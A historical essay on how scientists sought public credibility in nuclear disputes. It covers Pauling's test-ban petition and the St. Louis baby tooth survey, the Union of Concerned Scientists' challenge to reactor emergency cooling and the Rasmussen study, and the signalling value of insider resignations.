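Eisenhower's complaint applied to some parts of the petition more than others. Time's *He Believes*, a hostile 1960 article, objected that the genetic effect of fallout was still an open question and that Pauling had not mentioned inspections. The first objection is weaker now. Officials then assumed that doses below some threshold were safe, but most authorities now assume that risk rises with dose from zero, as The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (2014) points out. The second objection concerned diplomacy, where the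 signers had no special knowledge.

### The St. Louis committee

A month after the drafting, Commoner wrote to Pauling that he hoped to start a local group to put the facts about fallout before the public "so that people can decide for themselves". Edna Gellhorn, a former president of the local League of Women Voters, organised the founding meeting. Missouri Encyclopedia counts 185 charter members, including 36 doctors, nine Christian ministers and three rabbis, and 93 were women. Scientists and other citizens belonged to the same committee in St. Louis, whereas the atomic scientists of 1945 had kept their own federation and worked with churches and unions through a separate body.

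Many of the lay members came from the movement to ban the bomb, and the scientists had to talk them out of campaigning. Moore gives several reasons why the scientists chose not to campaign. Security investigators were still targeting scientists, so any political position except support for the government was risky. The founders had already tried to get colleagues to take joint stands, but few could agree on one. Scientists also disagreed about how fallout affected health, and the founders thought the public had been shut out of a decision that belonged to it. Only the first reason concerns self-protection. Some AI research groups that decline to lobby now follow a similar rule.

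The committee published a newsletter, *Nuclear Information*, edited by the writer and activist Virginia Brodine, who made the scientists' articles readable for people with no scientific training. The committee's speakers visited Kiwanis clubs and other local groups. They explained what an isotope was and admitted what nobody yet knew, above all how fallout affected the body.

The Committee for Nuclear Information's research money came largely from the federal government, though not from the AEC. The US Public Health Service awarded Washington University's dental school $197,454 to measure strontium in teeth the committee collected, according to the committee's *Baby Tooth Survey*, a booklet from about 1960. In May 1960 the committee also announced a $10,000 grant from the J.M. Kaplan Fund, a New York foundation. Four years later a congressman revealed that the fund had been passing on money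 for the Central Intelligence Agency, a tie the committee could not have disclosed because it didn't know about it. STL Reporter's *Operation Tooth* says it is uncertain whether the St. Louis grant was part of this, and gives no evidence that the grant changed anything the committee published.

### Collecting the teeth

In 1958 the Public Health Service reported that milk in St. Louis contained more strontium-90 than milk in four other cities. It added that drinking such milk for a lifetime would give a person only about a quarter of the exposure it considered safe. That August the biochemist Herman Kalckar proposed in *Nature* that scientists measure children's exposure from their baby teeth. He began by saying that he was expressing no opinion on weapons tests.

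Baby teeth suited the purpose because a tooth that falls out at seven still contains roughly the strontium-90 the child absorbed around birth. Strontium-90 comes down in rain, plants take it up with calcium, cows eat the plants, and children and pregnant women drink the milk. The crown of a baby tooth hardens before birth and during infancy. Rosenthal explains in *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children* that a finished crown exchanges almost no mineral with the rest of the body, whereas the bones of the spine can replace up to 8% of their strontium in a year. The committee had to hurry because the teeth children were losing in 1958 had formed in about 1951, before the first hydrogen bombs, and would give a baseline that nobody could collect later.

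The survey began that December under Louise Reiss, a physician. Volunteers gave out forms through schools, libraries and dentists' offices. Parents recorded the child's date of birth, where the mother had lived during pregnancy, where the child had lived in its first year, and what milk it had drunk. The child got a button reading "I gave my tooth to science". Volunteers numbered and filed the teeth, and dentists sorted them and noted cavities and fillings. One tooth did not supply enough material for the laboratory, so staff pooled similar teeth and sent the batches to a commercial laboratory in New Jersey. They also sent bones and teeth from stillborn babies to check whether the two absorbed strontium alike.

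*Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth*, which Reiss published in *Science* in November 1961, reported the first results, based on 20,439 teeth collected in 1959 and 1960. Teeth and bone that developed under the same conditions contained strontium and calcium in the same ratio, so teeth could be measured in place of bone. Children born in 1954 had far more strontium-90 in their incisors than children born in 1951. Reiss also found that about 5,000 teeth a year from one area would be enough to follow the trend, a tenth of what the committee had set out to collect. The committee eventually collected more than 300,000 teeth.

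The AEC already had measurements from human bone, but Project Sunshine's researchers had collected the bones in secret and depended on whatever American diplomats and officers could get for them. The survey was valuable because it gave the committee a dated series of teeth from one population, donated by families who knew what the teeth were for. The committee also needed nobody's permission to collect them. The government could classify the design of a bomb, but fallout landed on everyone, and any parent could contribute a sample.

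Commoner had publicly opposed testing, so a listener might have expected him to call fallout dangerous whatever the facts. The survey also avoided this problem, because an outside laboratory measured the strontium in the incisors and he couldn't control what it found. If children had absorbed very little, the same procedure would have shown that.

### The attacks on Pauling and the committee

In June 1960 the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee called Pauling to testify about the petition. Senator Thomas Dodd, who attacked the Pugwash scientists on television a year later, ran the inquiry. Pauling offered the names of people he had written to, but refused to name those who had helped him collect signatures, saying the senators would use the names for reprisals. He risked prison for contempt of Congress. When he appeared again in October, the subcommittee didn't press its demand.

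Dodd defended the inquiry in a published letter, *The Case of Dr. Pauling* (1960). He said the subcommittee accepted the good faith of most signers and was asking only whether Communists had helped organise the petition and used it for propaganda. In March 1961 the subcommittee accused Pauling of "consistent pro-Soviet bias" (The Press, *Pro-Soviet Bias*, 1961).

The inquiry also won him sympathy. The Harvard Crimson's *Men of Good Will* (1960) called it persecution. Scientists who shared his aims were less sympathetic. In *Outspoken Scientist*, a profile published that December in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Helen Allison admired his courage but wrote that his "unqualified absolutes" struck more knowledgeable people as irresponsible, and that very few outstanding scientists had signed. That last claim was a little harsh, since the first signers included Hermann Muller, who had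 won a Nobel Prize for showing that X-rays cause mutations. She also reported that many colleagues thought a scientist lost effectiveness by backing sweeping, utopian solutions.

The committee in St. Louis had an easier time than Pauling. De Chadarevian mentions some accusations of Communist sympathies, which Washington University resisted. The committee's neutrality may not explain the difference, because Pauling had been a target long before he took a side on testing. Senator Joseph McCarthy attacked him in 1950, and the government refused him a passport three times in 1952. One historical comparison cannot separate the effect of his advocacy from the effect of his reputation, though experiments on scientists who advocate policies can come closer.

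Commoner and Condon are the more useful case because they took a side publicly and also informed the public through a neutral committee. Their names were on the public petition, and families still sent teeth to a project that Commoner helped advise. The committee's neutrality was a rule about what its scientists would say in its name, so they could still hold opinions and express them elsewhere. Parents in St. Louis, at least, seem to have accepted this distinction or not to have cared about it.

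### Moore's argument and the radicals' reply

Moore argues that fear of red-baiting, the practice of discrediting people as Communists, led scientists of the 1950s and early 1960s to call their efforts "apolitical" even when they were trying to change how science served the military. This explanation fits the committee well, since Condon knew better than most how much damage an accusation of disloyalty could do. But the scientists also disagreed about policy and believed that citizens should decide it. Either would have been a reason not to take sides even without the fear of red-baiting.

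She argues more broadly that scientists who organised in this way weakened their own authority, while scientific claims came to matter more in politics. The pacifists who refused weapons work, the St. Louis scientists who supplied the public with facts and the radicals who followed disagreed publicly about how a scientist ought to behave, which undermined the idea that scientists spoke with a single, disinterested voice. They also gave other people the means to use scientific evidence in their own arguments. In November 1961, women across the country demonstrated against the arms race and for their children's health, and they could judge for themselves what strontium-90 in milk meant to them.

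Gieryn had described scientists drawing boundaries to gain or protect authority. Moore thinks they sometimes knowingly give some of it up, and the committee is a good example, since its scientists declined to use their standing to recommend a policy. It is much less certain how far this caused the general loss of authority. Moore lists other causes, including pollution, new rules for research on human subjects, and the drug thalidomide, which caused birth defects. To show the change in mood, she contrasts *Time*, which made American scientists its "Men of the Year" in 1960, with *The Nation*, which called science a "war/space machine" in 1970. The two magazines had different politics, so the contrast exaggerates any change.

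Science for the People, which grew out of protests against the Vietnam War in 1968 and 1969, rejected the St. Louis model. Its members thought science already served the military and the wealthy. On that view, a scientist who only supplies facts has made a political choice, because the people with power keep deciding what scientists study and who benefits. The group demanded that speakers at scientific meetings discuss the political implications of their work, and some members turned down professional awards or used the ceremonies to denounce militarism. Members also sent instruments and books to scientists in Vietnam and helped farmers in Central America design new ways of growing crops.

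The radicals were right that an information service doesn't change who controls research. The St. Louis committee did nothing about who paid for physics. But its scientists had hardly hidden their politics, and the radicals had their own credibility problem. Anyone who knew the radicals' group would expect it to condemn all military research, so a sceptical listener learned very little when it condemned a particular project.

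### Choosing the facts

Even scientists who try not to take sides may favour one by choosing which facts to publish. It was known in 1958 that St. Louis milk contained more strontium-90 than milk from the other four cities surveyed, and that drinking it for a lifetime would give a person about a quarter of the exposure the government considered safe. A newsletter would alarm readers by leading with the first fact and calm them by leading with the second. Publishing both would not fully solve the problem, because many scientists doubted the government's safety threshold.

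Even the ranking was less meaningful than it sounded, because the survey covered only five cities. Rosenthal, who studied the teeth at the dental school, later found that children born in eastern Texas and New Orleans in 1957 had 23% more strontium-90 in their incisors than St. Louis children born that year. Californian children had about half as much as St. Louis children.

The choice of baseline made a still larger difference. Rosenthal's figures imply roughly a fivefold increase between St. Louis children born in 1952–54 and those born in 1956, while de Chadarevian reports a hundredfold increase between 1945 and 1964. Strontium-90 did not exist in the environment before the bomb, so choosing an early enough starting year can make the multiple almost arbitrarily large. These multiples do not show how many children would fall ill, because the survey measured exposure and did not follow the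 children's health. Rosenthal wrote in the early 1970s that the biological effects of such levels were still unknown.

The committee also chose its subjects. It studied fallout, the effects of a nuclear war on St. Louis, and Project Chariot, the AEC's plan to dig a harbour in Alaska with nuclear explosions, but it did no similar survey of Soviet weapons. A supporter of testing could have accepted every figure in the newsletter and still complained that it covered only one side of the issue.

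None of this makes the figures wrong, and a group can still be neutral in a narrower sense if it settles on its method before it knows the answer, publishes whatever it finds, and says what the finding leaves open. The tooth survey met that standard fairly well. The committee was less consistent about avoiding policy. In August 1962 the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* ran an article headed "CNI urges abandonment of nuclear race". Friedlander's *CNI & the Baby Tooth Survey* lists the article among the documents of the committee's history. The headline may have simplified the committee's position, but anyone who read it would have thought the committee had taken a side.

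### Who deserves credit for the test ban?

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Many accounts give the baby tooth survey much of the credit. The Appendix says the research "ultimately persuaded" President Kennedy to sign. De Chadarevian is more cautious, but she thinks the survey did more to shift American opinion than the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation, which had called in 1962 for a final end to tests.

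The evidence for a strong effect is mostly circumstantial. Members of the survey's advisory group made sure the administration knew of the work. Eric Reiss, a physician and Louise Reiss's husband, presented the results to the Senate in support of the treaty, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland*. The Reisses' son remembered Kennedy telephoning his mother at home to discuss the results. These accounts show that officials had heard of the findings, but not that the findings changed anyone's decision.

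Some of the credit given to the survey also conflicts with the dates. Missouri Encyclopedia suggests that the survey probably contributed to Eisenhower's temporary halt to testing, but the halt began in the fall of 1958, before the survey. The best-known figure, a fiftyfold rise between children born in 1950 and those born in 1963, came too late to influence the treaty, because children born in 1963 didn't start losing their teeth until about 1970. In the year of the treaty, the committee did announce a thirtyfold rise since 1951, which is probably closer to what the senators heard.

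If either effort helped bring about the halt of 1958, it was more likely the petition, which Pauling had delivered to the United Nations that January. But before Pauling's petition, the Democratic candidate Adlai Stevenson had called for an end to testing in his 1956 presidential campaign, after seeking Commoner's advice (Common Dreams, 2017). Neither effort explains why the Soviet government agreed to a treaty in 1963. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which had frightened both governments, was probably a bigger reason.

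The petition and the survey supported each other in one respect. The teeth showed that strontium-90 was getting into children but not that it harmed them. Pauling and others who were willing to go beyond the measurements claimed that it did. Kennedy used that claim in July 1963, when he spoke for the treaty on television and mentioned children with cancer in their bones. The survey made it harder for listeners to dismiss the danger as affecting only Pacific islanders.

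The treaty dealt more with fallout, the committee's subject, than with Pauling's demand for an end to all nuclear tests as a first step towards disarmament. The three governments moved their tests underground, where they released far less fallout, and kept building weapons. Strontium levels in milk fell after 1964, and the survey's scientists found it harder and harder to raise money. The committee turned to pollution and renamed itself the Committee for Environmental Information. Pauling received the Nobel Peace Prize for 1962, but underground testing continued for decades, and facts about strontium in children's teeth gave the public little reason to object to it.

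## How did the critics of reactor safety win a hearing against the industry's own experts?

The St. Louis scientists could study fallout without the AEC's help because any family could send them a tooth. Critics of nuclear power plants had no such independent source of data, because in 1971 only the AEC, its contractors and the reactor manufacturers could test a reactor's safety systems. A small group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, therefore used the AEC's own test results to argue that nobody knew whether the systems would work.

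Scientists and students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, including the physicists Henry Kendall and Kurt Gottfried, founded the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) in 1969. They wanted researchers to turn from weapons to environmental and social problems. In 1971 UCS opposed an operating licence for the Pilgrim nuclear plant near Plymouth, Massachusetts, and Kendall and his colleague Daniel Ford took up reactor safety. Neither was a reactor engineer. At first they were outsiders, without the privileged access to the Atomic Energy Commission's work that they needed to examine the technology they criticised.

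### What emergency cooling has to do

A power reactor's fuel sits inside long zirconium tubes, and water flowing past them carries away the heat. If the largest pipe breaks, the water escapes within moments. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps giving off heat, and the emergency core cooling system has to spray or flood the core before the tubes get too hot. Hot zirconium reacts with steam, which adds heat and produces hydrogen that can burn or explode. The metal also turns brittle and may shatter, or it may swell and block the gaps between the tubes. Either way, the emergency water can't circulate properly, and the core may melt.

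Until the mid-1960s the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) relied on the building around the reactor to contain any radioactive material that escaped. In October 1967 a task force under William Ergen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory acknowledged that a molten core might break through the building, which left public safety heavily dependent on emergency cooling. The AEC published the task force's report, but according to a history from its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the press release didn't indicate what the task force had found, and the AEC withdrew the report's number, which made copies harder to get.

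In November and December 1970, AEC contractors in Idaho ran four small tests in which they heated a model core electrically, let the water escape through a break and then injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure kept about 90% of the coolant from reaching the core, and it ran out through the same break. The model was crude. Its core was nine inches long, compared with twelve feet in a power reactor, and it had one cooling loop where real plants had two to four, so the coolant had fewer ways to reach the core. One scientist who worked on the tests felt "pretty sure we can flood the core" in a real plant but could not say by what margin. The tests mainly undermined the calculations on which the AEC based its licences, because those calculations had not predicted the result.

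Oak Ridge researchers also challenged the manufacturers' claim that the metal tubes would survive as long as they stayed below 2,700 degrees Fahrenheit. They found that the metal became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500 degrees, or thirty-five minutes at 1,950. They also found that the tubes might swell by more than 100%, whereas industry experiments had put the limit at 60%.

The AEC tried to keep these results private, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it, until two committee members heard about them on a visit to Idaho. On May 26, 1971, the *Washington Post* reported the failed tests on its front page. By then the contractor had taken the test model apart, and the AEC official in charge of safety research said there was no money to reassemble it.

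On June 19 the AEC announced interim rules for emergency cooling without waiting for the task force it had set up to study the problem. Plant owners had to show that the tubes would stay below 2,300 degrees after a pipe break. Some would have to run their reactors at lower power to comply. The NRC history concludes that the AEC hurried mainly for political reasons. More than fifty plant applications were waiting, Congress was about to hold hearings on licensing, and President Nixon had just endorsed a new type of reactor that the AEC badly wanted to build.

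### Arguing from the AEC's own reports

UCS answered in July with a report that called emergency cooling systems "likely to fail" and warned of a peacetime catastrophe. UCS asked the AEC to stop issuing operating licences and to let an independent group assess the plants already running. In October it attacked the interim rules, arguing that 2,300 degrees was too hot and that the computer programs were "highly inadequate". The July report contained no new information about emergency cooling, but it explained the problem in terms that reporters could use, and the television networks covered it.

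Listeners could take this seriously without trusting Kendall on reactors, because the AEC's own contractors had reported the failed tests. Warnings that embarrass the speaker's own employer deserve the most weight. The researchers did have one reason to stress bad news, since eight of the twelve people supporting the Idaho programme were about to lose their jobs for lack of money, and an unsolved safety problem is a good argument for more research. But they had measured where the water went, and the AEC did not dispute the measurement.

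UCS had weaker evidence for its claim that emergency cooling was likely to fail than for its claim that the system was unproven. The Idaho tests had shown that the calculations were unreliable, but not that cooling would fail in a full-sized plant. In December 1978 engineers in Idaho finally cut the coolant supply to a small reactor with a nuclear core, and the emergency system cooled it. UCS had been right that the AEC lacked proof, but the test suggested it was wrong to expect the system to fail.

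Some of the AEC's own experts shared the narrower doubt. William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety research at Oak Ridge, wrote to the AEC that his staff questioned whether the temperature limit would keep the tubes from turning brittle. Members of the AEC's task force disagreed with each other about the computer programs. These people kept their reservations inside the government. But in December 1971, the board considering a licence for the Indian Point II plant in New York announced that it did not have enough information to grant one. The decision gave opponents of other plants reason to raise the same objection.

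The AEC also had a new chairman, James Schlesinger, who told an industry meeting that October not to expect the agency to "fight the industry's political, social, and commercial battles". According to the NRC's short history, the AEC called a national hearing because it hoped to settle the question once instead of plant by plant.

### The hearings of 1972 and 1973

The hearing ran from January 27, 1972, to July 25, 1973, with about six months of sessions. According to Ford and Kendall (1974), in *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems*, the AEC's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers and eighteen utilities took part on one side. Sixty citizens' groups from around the country took part on the other, with UCS as their technical arm. The three board members were AEC employees, so the agency was judging its own policy.

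As a party to the hearing, UCS could nevertheless question witnesses and put documents in front of them, which got it testimony it could not have obtained by asking. The oral testimony alone ran to 20,000 pages. Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, of the AEC's regulatory staff, testified that they had advised against the interim rules. Researchers from Oak Ridge repeated in public much of what Cottrell had told the AEC in private. Ford and Kendall wrote that no earlier hearing had let the public investigate the AEC's safety policy and how the agency had arrived at it. They had an interest in calling their own case unprecedented, but the length of the record and the identity of the witnesses support their claim.

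Access of this kind comes with fewer conditions than an invitation, which the host can withdraw. A legal procedure gave Kendall and Ford the right to question witnesses, so the AEC couldn't stop them just because the answers were embarrassing. They also didn't have to persuade Rosen or anyone at Oak Ridge to join a campaign, because the witnesses only had to answer their questions truthfully.

In December 1973 the AEC replaced the interim rules. It lowered the temperature limit for the tubes by a hundred degrees, to 2,200, and limited how much of the metal could oxidise. The critics did not get the moratorium they had asked for. Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate, and the environmental group Friends of the Earth had already sued to stop twenty plants from operating under the interim rules (Environmental Law Reporter, *Injunction Sought Against Operation of Twenty Nuclear Power Plants*, 1973).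 The plants kept their licences, and in May 1975 a federal appeals court found that the AEC had not acted arbitrarily in refusing to shut them down or reduce their power (Environmental Law Reporter, *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 1975).

### The Rasmussen study

Before the hearing ended, the AEC told Congress that it had begun a study of how likely a serious reactor accident was. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led the study, which took three years and cost millions of dollars. Engineers usually call the resulting report WASH-1400, after its number. Stephen Hanauer, who had chaired the AEC's task force on emergency cooling, came to support the idea but was uneasy. "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" he wondered, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

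No commercial reactor had ever melted down in the way the study considered, so Rasmussen's team could not estimate the risk by counting accidents. Instead, it broke the plant into parts, estimated how often each one failed and worked out which combinations of failures would melt the core. Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps, either of which can cool it, and each fails once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in a million attempts (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). But if a fire also disables both pumps once in 10,000 attempts, the chance of losing both is about a hundred times higher and depends almost entirely on the fire. Engineers call the loss of both pumps to a single event a common cause failure, and much of the argument over the study was about whether Rasmussen's team had allowed enough for such failures.

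In 1974, UCS and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, examined a draft of the Reactor Safety Study and concluded that it seriously underestimated the hazards (Gruss, *Union of Concerned Scientists Criticizes AEC Safety Report*, *Harvard Crimson*, 1974). The AEC's regulatory staff also thought parts of the draft were too optimistic, but their director wrote that they were in "substantial agreement" that the risk was very low (Muntzing, *Review of the Reactor Safety Study*).

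The NRC, which had taken over regulation that January, released the final version on October 30, 1975. In its press release, the NRC put the chance that a reactor accident would kill a person living near a plant at one in five billion a year, and described nuclear plants as about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities. Those comparisons came from the executive summary, whose charts counted only people who would die soon after an accident. Rasmussen's team had calculated deaths from cancers that radiation could cause years later in the body of the study, but left them out of the charts that most people saw.

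### What the Lewis review upheld

Representative Morris Udall, who chaired a House committee with authority over nuclear energy, wrote to the NRC about his misgivings over the study, especially its summary. In July 1977 the NRC appointed a seven-member review group chaired by Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Some members had criticised the study, some had defended it and others had not been involved. One member, Walter Loewenstein, worked for the electric utilities' research institute. Another, Frank von Hippel of Princeton, was much more sceptical of the study than his colleagues. A third, Robert Budnitz, became deputy director of the NRC's research office a month before the group reported. Lewis told the NRC that the commissioners had never tried to influence the group.

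The table shows the main criticisms, which came from UCS and many others, and how Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues judged them in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978).

| Criticism | Judgment of the review group |
|---|---|
| The margins of error were too narrow | Upheld; they were "greatly understated" |
| The executive summary misled readers | Upheld |
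| The team evaded or ignored sound criticism | Upheld in a number of cases |
| Fires, earthquakes and human mistakes might add more risk than the team allowed | Upheld as a doubt |
| The study made a melted core look less likely than it was | Not upheld; the group could not tell whether the figure was too high or too low |
| The method itself was unsound | Rejected, though von Hippel doubted that it could give much confidence in very low figures |
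| The team had been dishonest | Rejected, with von Hippel dissociating himself from the discussion |

Lewis's group was especially scornful of how Rasmussen's team had handled one common cause failure, in which a reactor fails to shut down when it should. The team's high and low estimates differed by a factor of a million, and it took their geometric mean, the square root of their product. If the high estimate were one in 1,000 and the low one in a billion, this would give one in a million, a thousand times less than the high estimate. The low estimate had no bearing on the problem, so including it only made the danger look smaller.

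Some of the team's replies to critics were also wrong. Reviewers had worried that a melted core would contaminate groundwater, and the team replied that strontium-90 in a nearby river would stay well below the legal limit. Lewis's group used the study's own numbers and calculated a level ten times the limit. A reviewer from a company that had examined the draft told the group that 34 of the 45 deficiencies his colleagues had found remained in the final version.

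UCS had less success with its most serious accusation, that the study team had deliberately kept out damaging information. In a long critique of August 1977, it described memoranda in which E. Gilbert, an engineer on the study, set out two ways of covering quality control at nuclear plants. The team could look only for evidence that quality control worked, or it could examine the defects that inspectors had found. Ford took the accusation to Lewis's group and asked for an investigation. The group noted that Gilbert had recommended the second, honest course, and it found the charge of dishonesty "without merit". It also said that nobody should have seriously considered the first.

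The record looks worse for the team than that verdict suggests. The team left out a whole section on quality control that Gilbert had helped to prepare, explaining that it was not relevant to the task. But Gilbert told the group that the facts were indisputable and that leaving them out had been the right decision because opponents of nuclear power could misuse them. This does not prove that the team lied, but it is close to what Ford had complained about. Because UCS alleged dishonesty in the whole project, the group could respond to a broader charge than the evidence supported.

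Most of the people competent to review the study worked for the reactor industry, where, Lewis and his colleagues wrote, "there were surely some inhibitions". The remaining critics ranged from capable to incompetent. The group complained that careful comments were lost among careless ones, and that some of the NRC's staff had responded with a "siege mentality", defending even indefensible calculations.

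On January 18, 1979, the NRC accepted the findings. In a statement that its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979), it withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. Anyone who asked for a copy would now get the Lewis review with it. The NRC did not repudiate the whole study, and it wanted its staff to use the method more widely wherever they had enough data, as Lewis's group had advised.

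The industry read the review differently. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, prepared for the utilities' research institute, agreed that the study's margins of error were much too small but argued that it had probably overstated the risk by a factor of about twelve. Lewis told a television interviewer that he had no reason to think the risk was either overstated or understated (The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*), so UCS and the utilities could each quote part of his answer in their favor.

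Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread the leak and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The 1972 hearings had concentrated on the largest possible pipe break. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and human error as important dangers, and Lewis's group had complained that the NRC paid too little attention to that finding. UCS counts a "prescient warning" about the plant among its achievements, but Rasmussen's study, which UCS had attacked, was a better guide to this kind of accident than UCS's own campaign on emergency cooling.

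### Whom people believed

UCS had gained some support from a licensing board and a congressman, but most prominent physicists did not side with it. On January 16, 1975, two groups of scientists released opposing letters in Washington. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, organised one, which 31 others co-signed. They saw "no reasonable alternative" to more nuclear power and thought its critics lacked perspective on the fuel crisis. Eight scientists signed the other with Nader, warning President Ford that a rush to build plants would lead people to overlook safety. UCS organised that letter, though the signers spoke as individuals, according to Physics Today's *The Federation of American Scientists raises its voice*.

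Several people from the earlier disputes signed one letter or the other. Willard Libby and Glenn Seaborg, both formerly of the AEC, signed Bethe's, as did Rasmussen, whose supposedly neutral study was still unfinished. Barry Commoner and Linus Pauling signed Nader's, along with Kendall. Bethe's letter had eleven Nobel laureates and Nader's had five, but these counts don't show what scientists in general thought, because the organisers chose whom to ask. The letters also addressed somewhat different questions. Bethe's group argued that the country needed the energy, while Nader's argued that utilities might build and run even a well-designed plant badly.

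Charles Schwartz, a physicist at Berkeley and a member of Science for the People, looked up the business ties of the scientists who signed Bethe's letter. In *Corporate Connections of Notable Scientists* (1975), he reported that 14 of the 26 who worked at universities had sat on the boards of large companies and that four more had been consultants. Nine of the 26 had held senior posts in the AEC's system. The letter had given only their professional affiliations. Schwartz thought their commitments might limit which solutions they considered, though he did not accuse them of bad faith.

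Schwartz's list mixes strong evidence with weak. Robert Bacher's seat on the board of Detroit Edison, a utility that had led a consortium to build a reactor, is plainly relevant, but John Bardeen's seat on the Xerox board isn't. Schwartz also didn't search for similar ties among the eight scientists who signed with Nader. Still, the relevant ties could have helped readers judge the letter, and they had to learn of them from an opponent. The *San Francisco Chronicle*, which had printed the letter in full, never published Schwartz's reply.

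Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist who signed the joint statement with Bethe, was soon answering questions about it. In an office memorandum that February, Lederberg (1975) wrote that he was dismayed that so many people had reacted to a single sentence about the urgency of expanding energy production without reading the rest. A short joint statement carries the authority of everyone who signs it, but few signers can add their own qualifications.

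Most of the public also disagreed with UCS about building more plants. In 1975, four years after the tests in Idaho made the front page, Time reported a Harris poll in which some 63% of Americans favoured it. The poll doesn't show whom they trusted, because a person could believe Kendall about emergency cooling, be glad that the AEC had tightened its rules, and still want the electricity.

Around 1980 the political scientists Stanley Rothman and Robert Lichter surveyed scientists from a standard professional directory and journalists at leading national news organisations. Most of the scientists supported nuclear power, and specialists in nuclear energy supported it most strongly, while the journalists were far more doubtful. Rothman and Lichter took this as evidence that the press gave critics such as UCS more standing than other scientists did. The specialists knew the most about reactors,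 but many also earned their living from them, and an opinion survey can't determine whether their support came from their knowledge or their careers. The surveys also came after Three Mile Island, so they are poor evidence of what either group thought during the hearings.

Some physicists still faulted UCS for the campaign decades later. In a 2005 letter remembering Bethe, published by the American Physical Society, one writer called UCS's 1973 stand "incorrect and counterproductive" and thought it had distracted people from the group's more important work against the arms race. The writer criticized the group's judgment but did not suggest that anyone had paid UCS to reach its conclusions.

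### Money from worried people

The Union of Concerned Scientists now takes money only from individuals and independent foundations, and refuses corporate and government grants "to protect our independence". It gives no date for the rule, so the rule may not have applied during the hearings. The rule is stricter than those of the other groups in this history, and both the St. Louis tooth survey and the Federation of American Scientists accepted federal money.

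Refusing industry and government money removes an obvious reason for the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) to play down a danger, but not the temptation to exaggerate one. People often give to a group like UCS because they are worried, and they may stop if it tells them there is less to worry about. Income from frightened donors is a secondary interest just as a consulting fee is, but it rewards alarm. UCS reports more than 109,000 donors, so no single donor has the hold over it that Cyrus Eaton might have had over Pugwash. But having many donors helps only if they want different things. If most of them fear the same technology, they can push the group in one direction without coordinating.

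UCS's November 2018 report, *The Nuclear Power Dilemma*, is some evidence against this objection. Many American plants were losing money, and UCS's analysts worried that utilities would replace them with natural gas plants, adding to climate change. They favoured temporary public support for some of the threatened plants, provided they met strong safety standards. Supporters who had joined UCS to fight nuclear power would probably not have wanted that conclusion.

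It is only a moderately hard test, though. By 2018 many of UCS's supporters cared more about climate change than about reactors, so they may have welcomed the report. UCS had told its donors that another danger was more pressing than reactors, not that reactors were safer than they feared, and it went on criticising the safety of nuclear plants. A report lowering UCS's own estimate of a danger it had raised money to fight would be better evidence.

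Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates environmental organisations, published *Carbon-Free Nuclear Energy and the Union of Concerned Scientists*, which accused UCS of opposing nuclear power without admitting it. The writer quoted UCS's submission to regulators in Minnesota, which argued that each dollar a utility spent on nuclear power was "one less spent on clean energy". He conceded, however, that he had found no case in more than a decade of UCS openly calling for an existing plant to close, and he had left it off his list of more than 200 groups opposed to nuclear power. He expected complaints that he had been too lenient, but the one he received came from a UCS member, who wrote that UCS wasn't against nuclear power at all.

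## Does a critic gain credibility by leaving, or by staying inside?

The critics of reactor safety soon gained support from inside the industry and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In early 1976, four engineers who had worked on designing or licensing reactors quit their jobs and told the public that the plants were unsafe. People listened partly because of what the engineers knew and partly because few people would give up a good salary to support a claim they thought was false.

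Economists call an act of this kind a costly signal. People believe it because an insincere person would find it too expensive to copy. Let C be what resigning costs an insider in pay, shares and career, and let R be what other people give her for doing it, such as fame, a new job or a book contract. A sincere critic also gains V, the value to her of speaking freely and no longer helping to build something she fears. She resigns if R + V is greater than C. An insincere critic has no V and resigns only if R alone is greater than C. A resignation can therefore separate the two only when

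R < C < R + V

Suppose quitting costs $500,000, the outside rewards are worth $100,000, and speaking freely is worth $600,000 to a sincere critic. She will quit and an impostor won't. If a publisher and a new employer raise the rewards to $550,000, both will quit, and listeners can no longer tell them apart. If the rewards stay at $100,000 but the cost of quitting rises to $800,000, neither will quit, so a company can keep sincere critics quiet by paying them well.

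Listeners can only guess at these amounts, and they can't take into account a sacrifice they never hear about. That is why Joseph Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos in 1944 persuaded nobody at the time. The inequality also concerns only sincerity. Someone devoted to a cause may have a very large V and make the sacrifice whatever the evidence. To judge whether the danger is real, a listener still needs a reason to think this critic would have kept quiet if the plants had been safe.

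### Gofman and Tamplin at Livermore

John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin gave listeners a reason to trust them shortly before they became famous. In 1969 the physicist Ernest Sternglass claimed that fallout from bomb tests had killed about 400,000 American infants, and the AEC asked Gofman's group at Livermore to check. Tamplin estimated about 4,000 deaths. According to The Nation's *John Gofman's Nuclear Courage*, a sympathetic obituary, AEC officials wanted the two men to publish their criticism of Sternglass without Tamplin's own estimate, and they refused. That estimate was 99% lower than Sternglass's, which was evidence that they didn't raise the alarm by habit.

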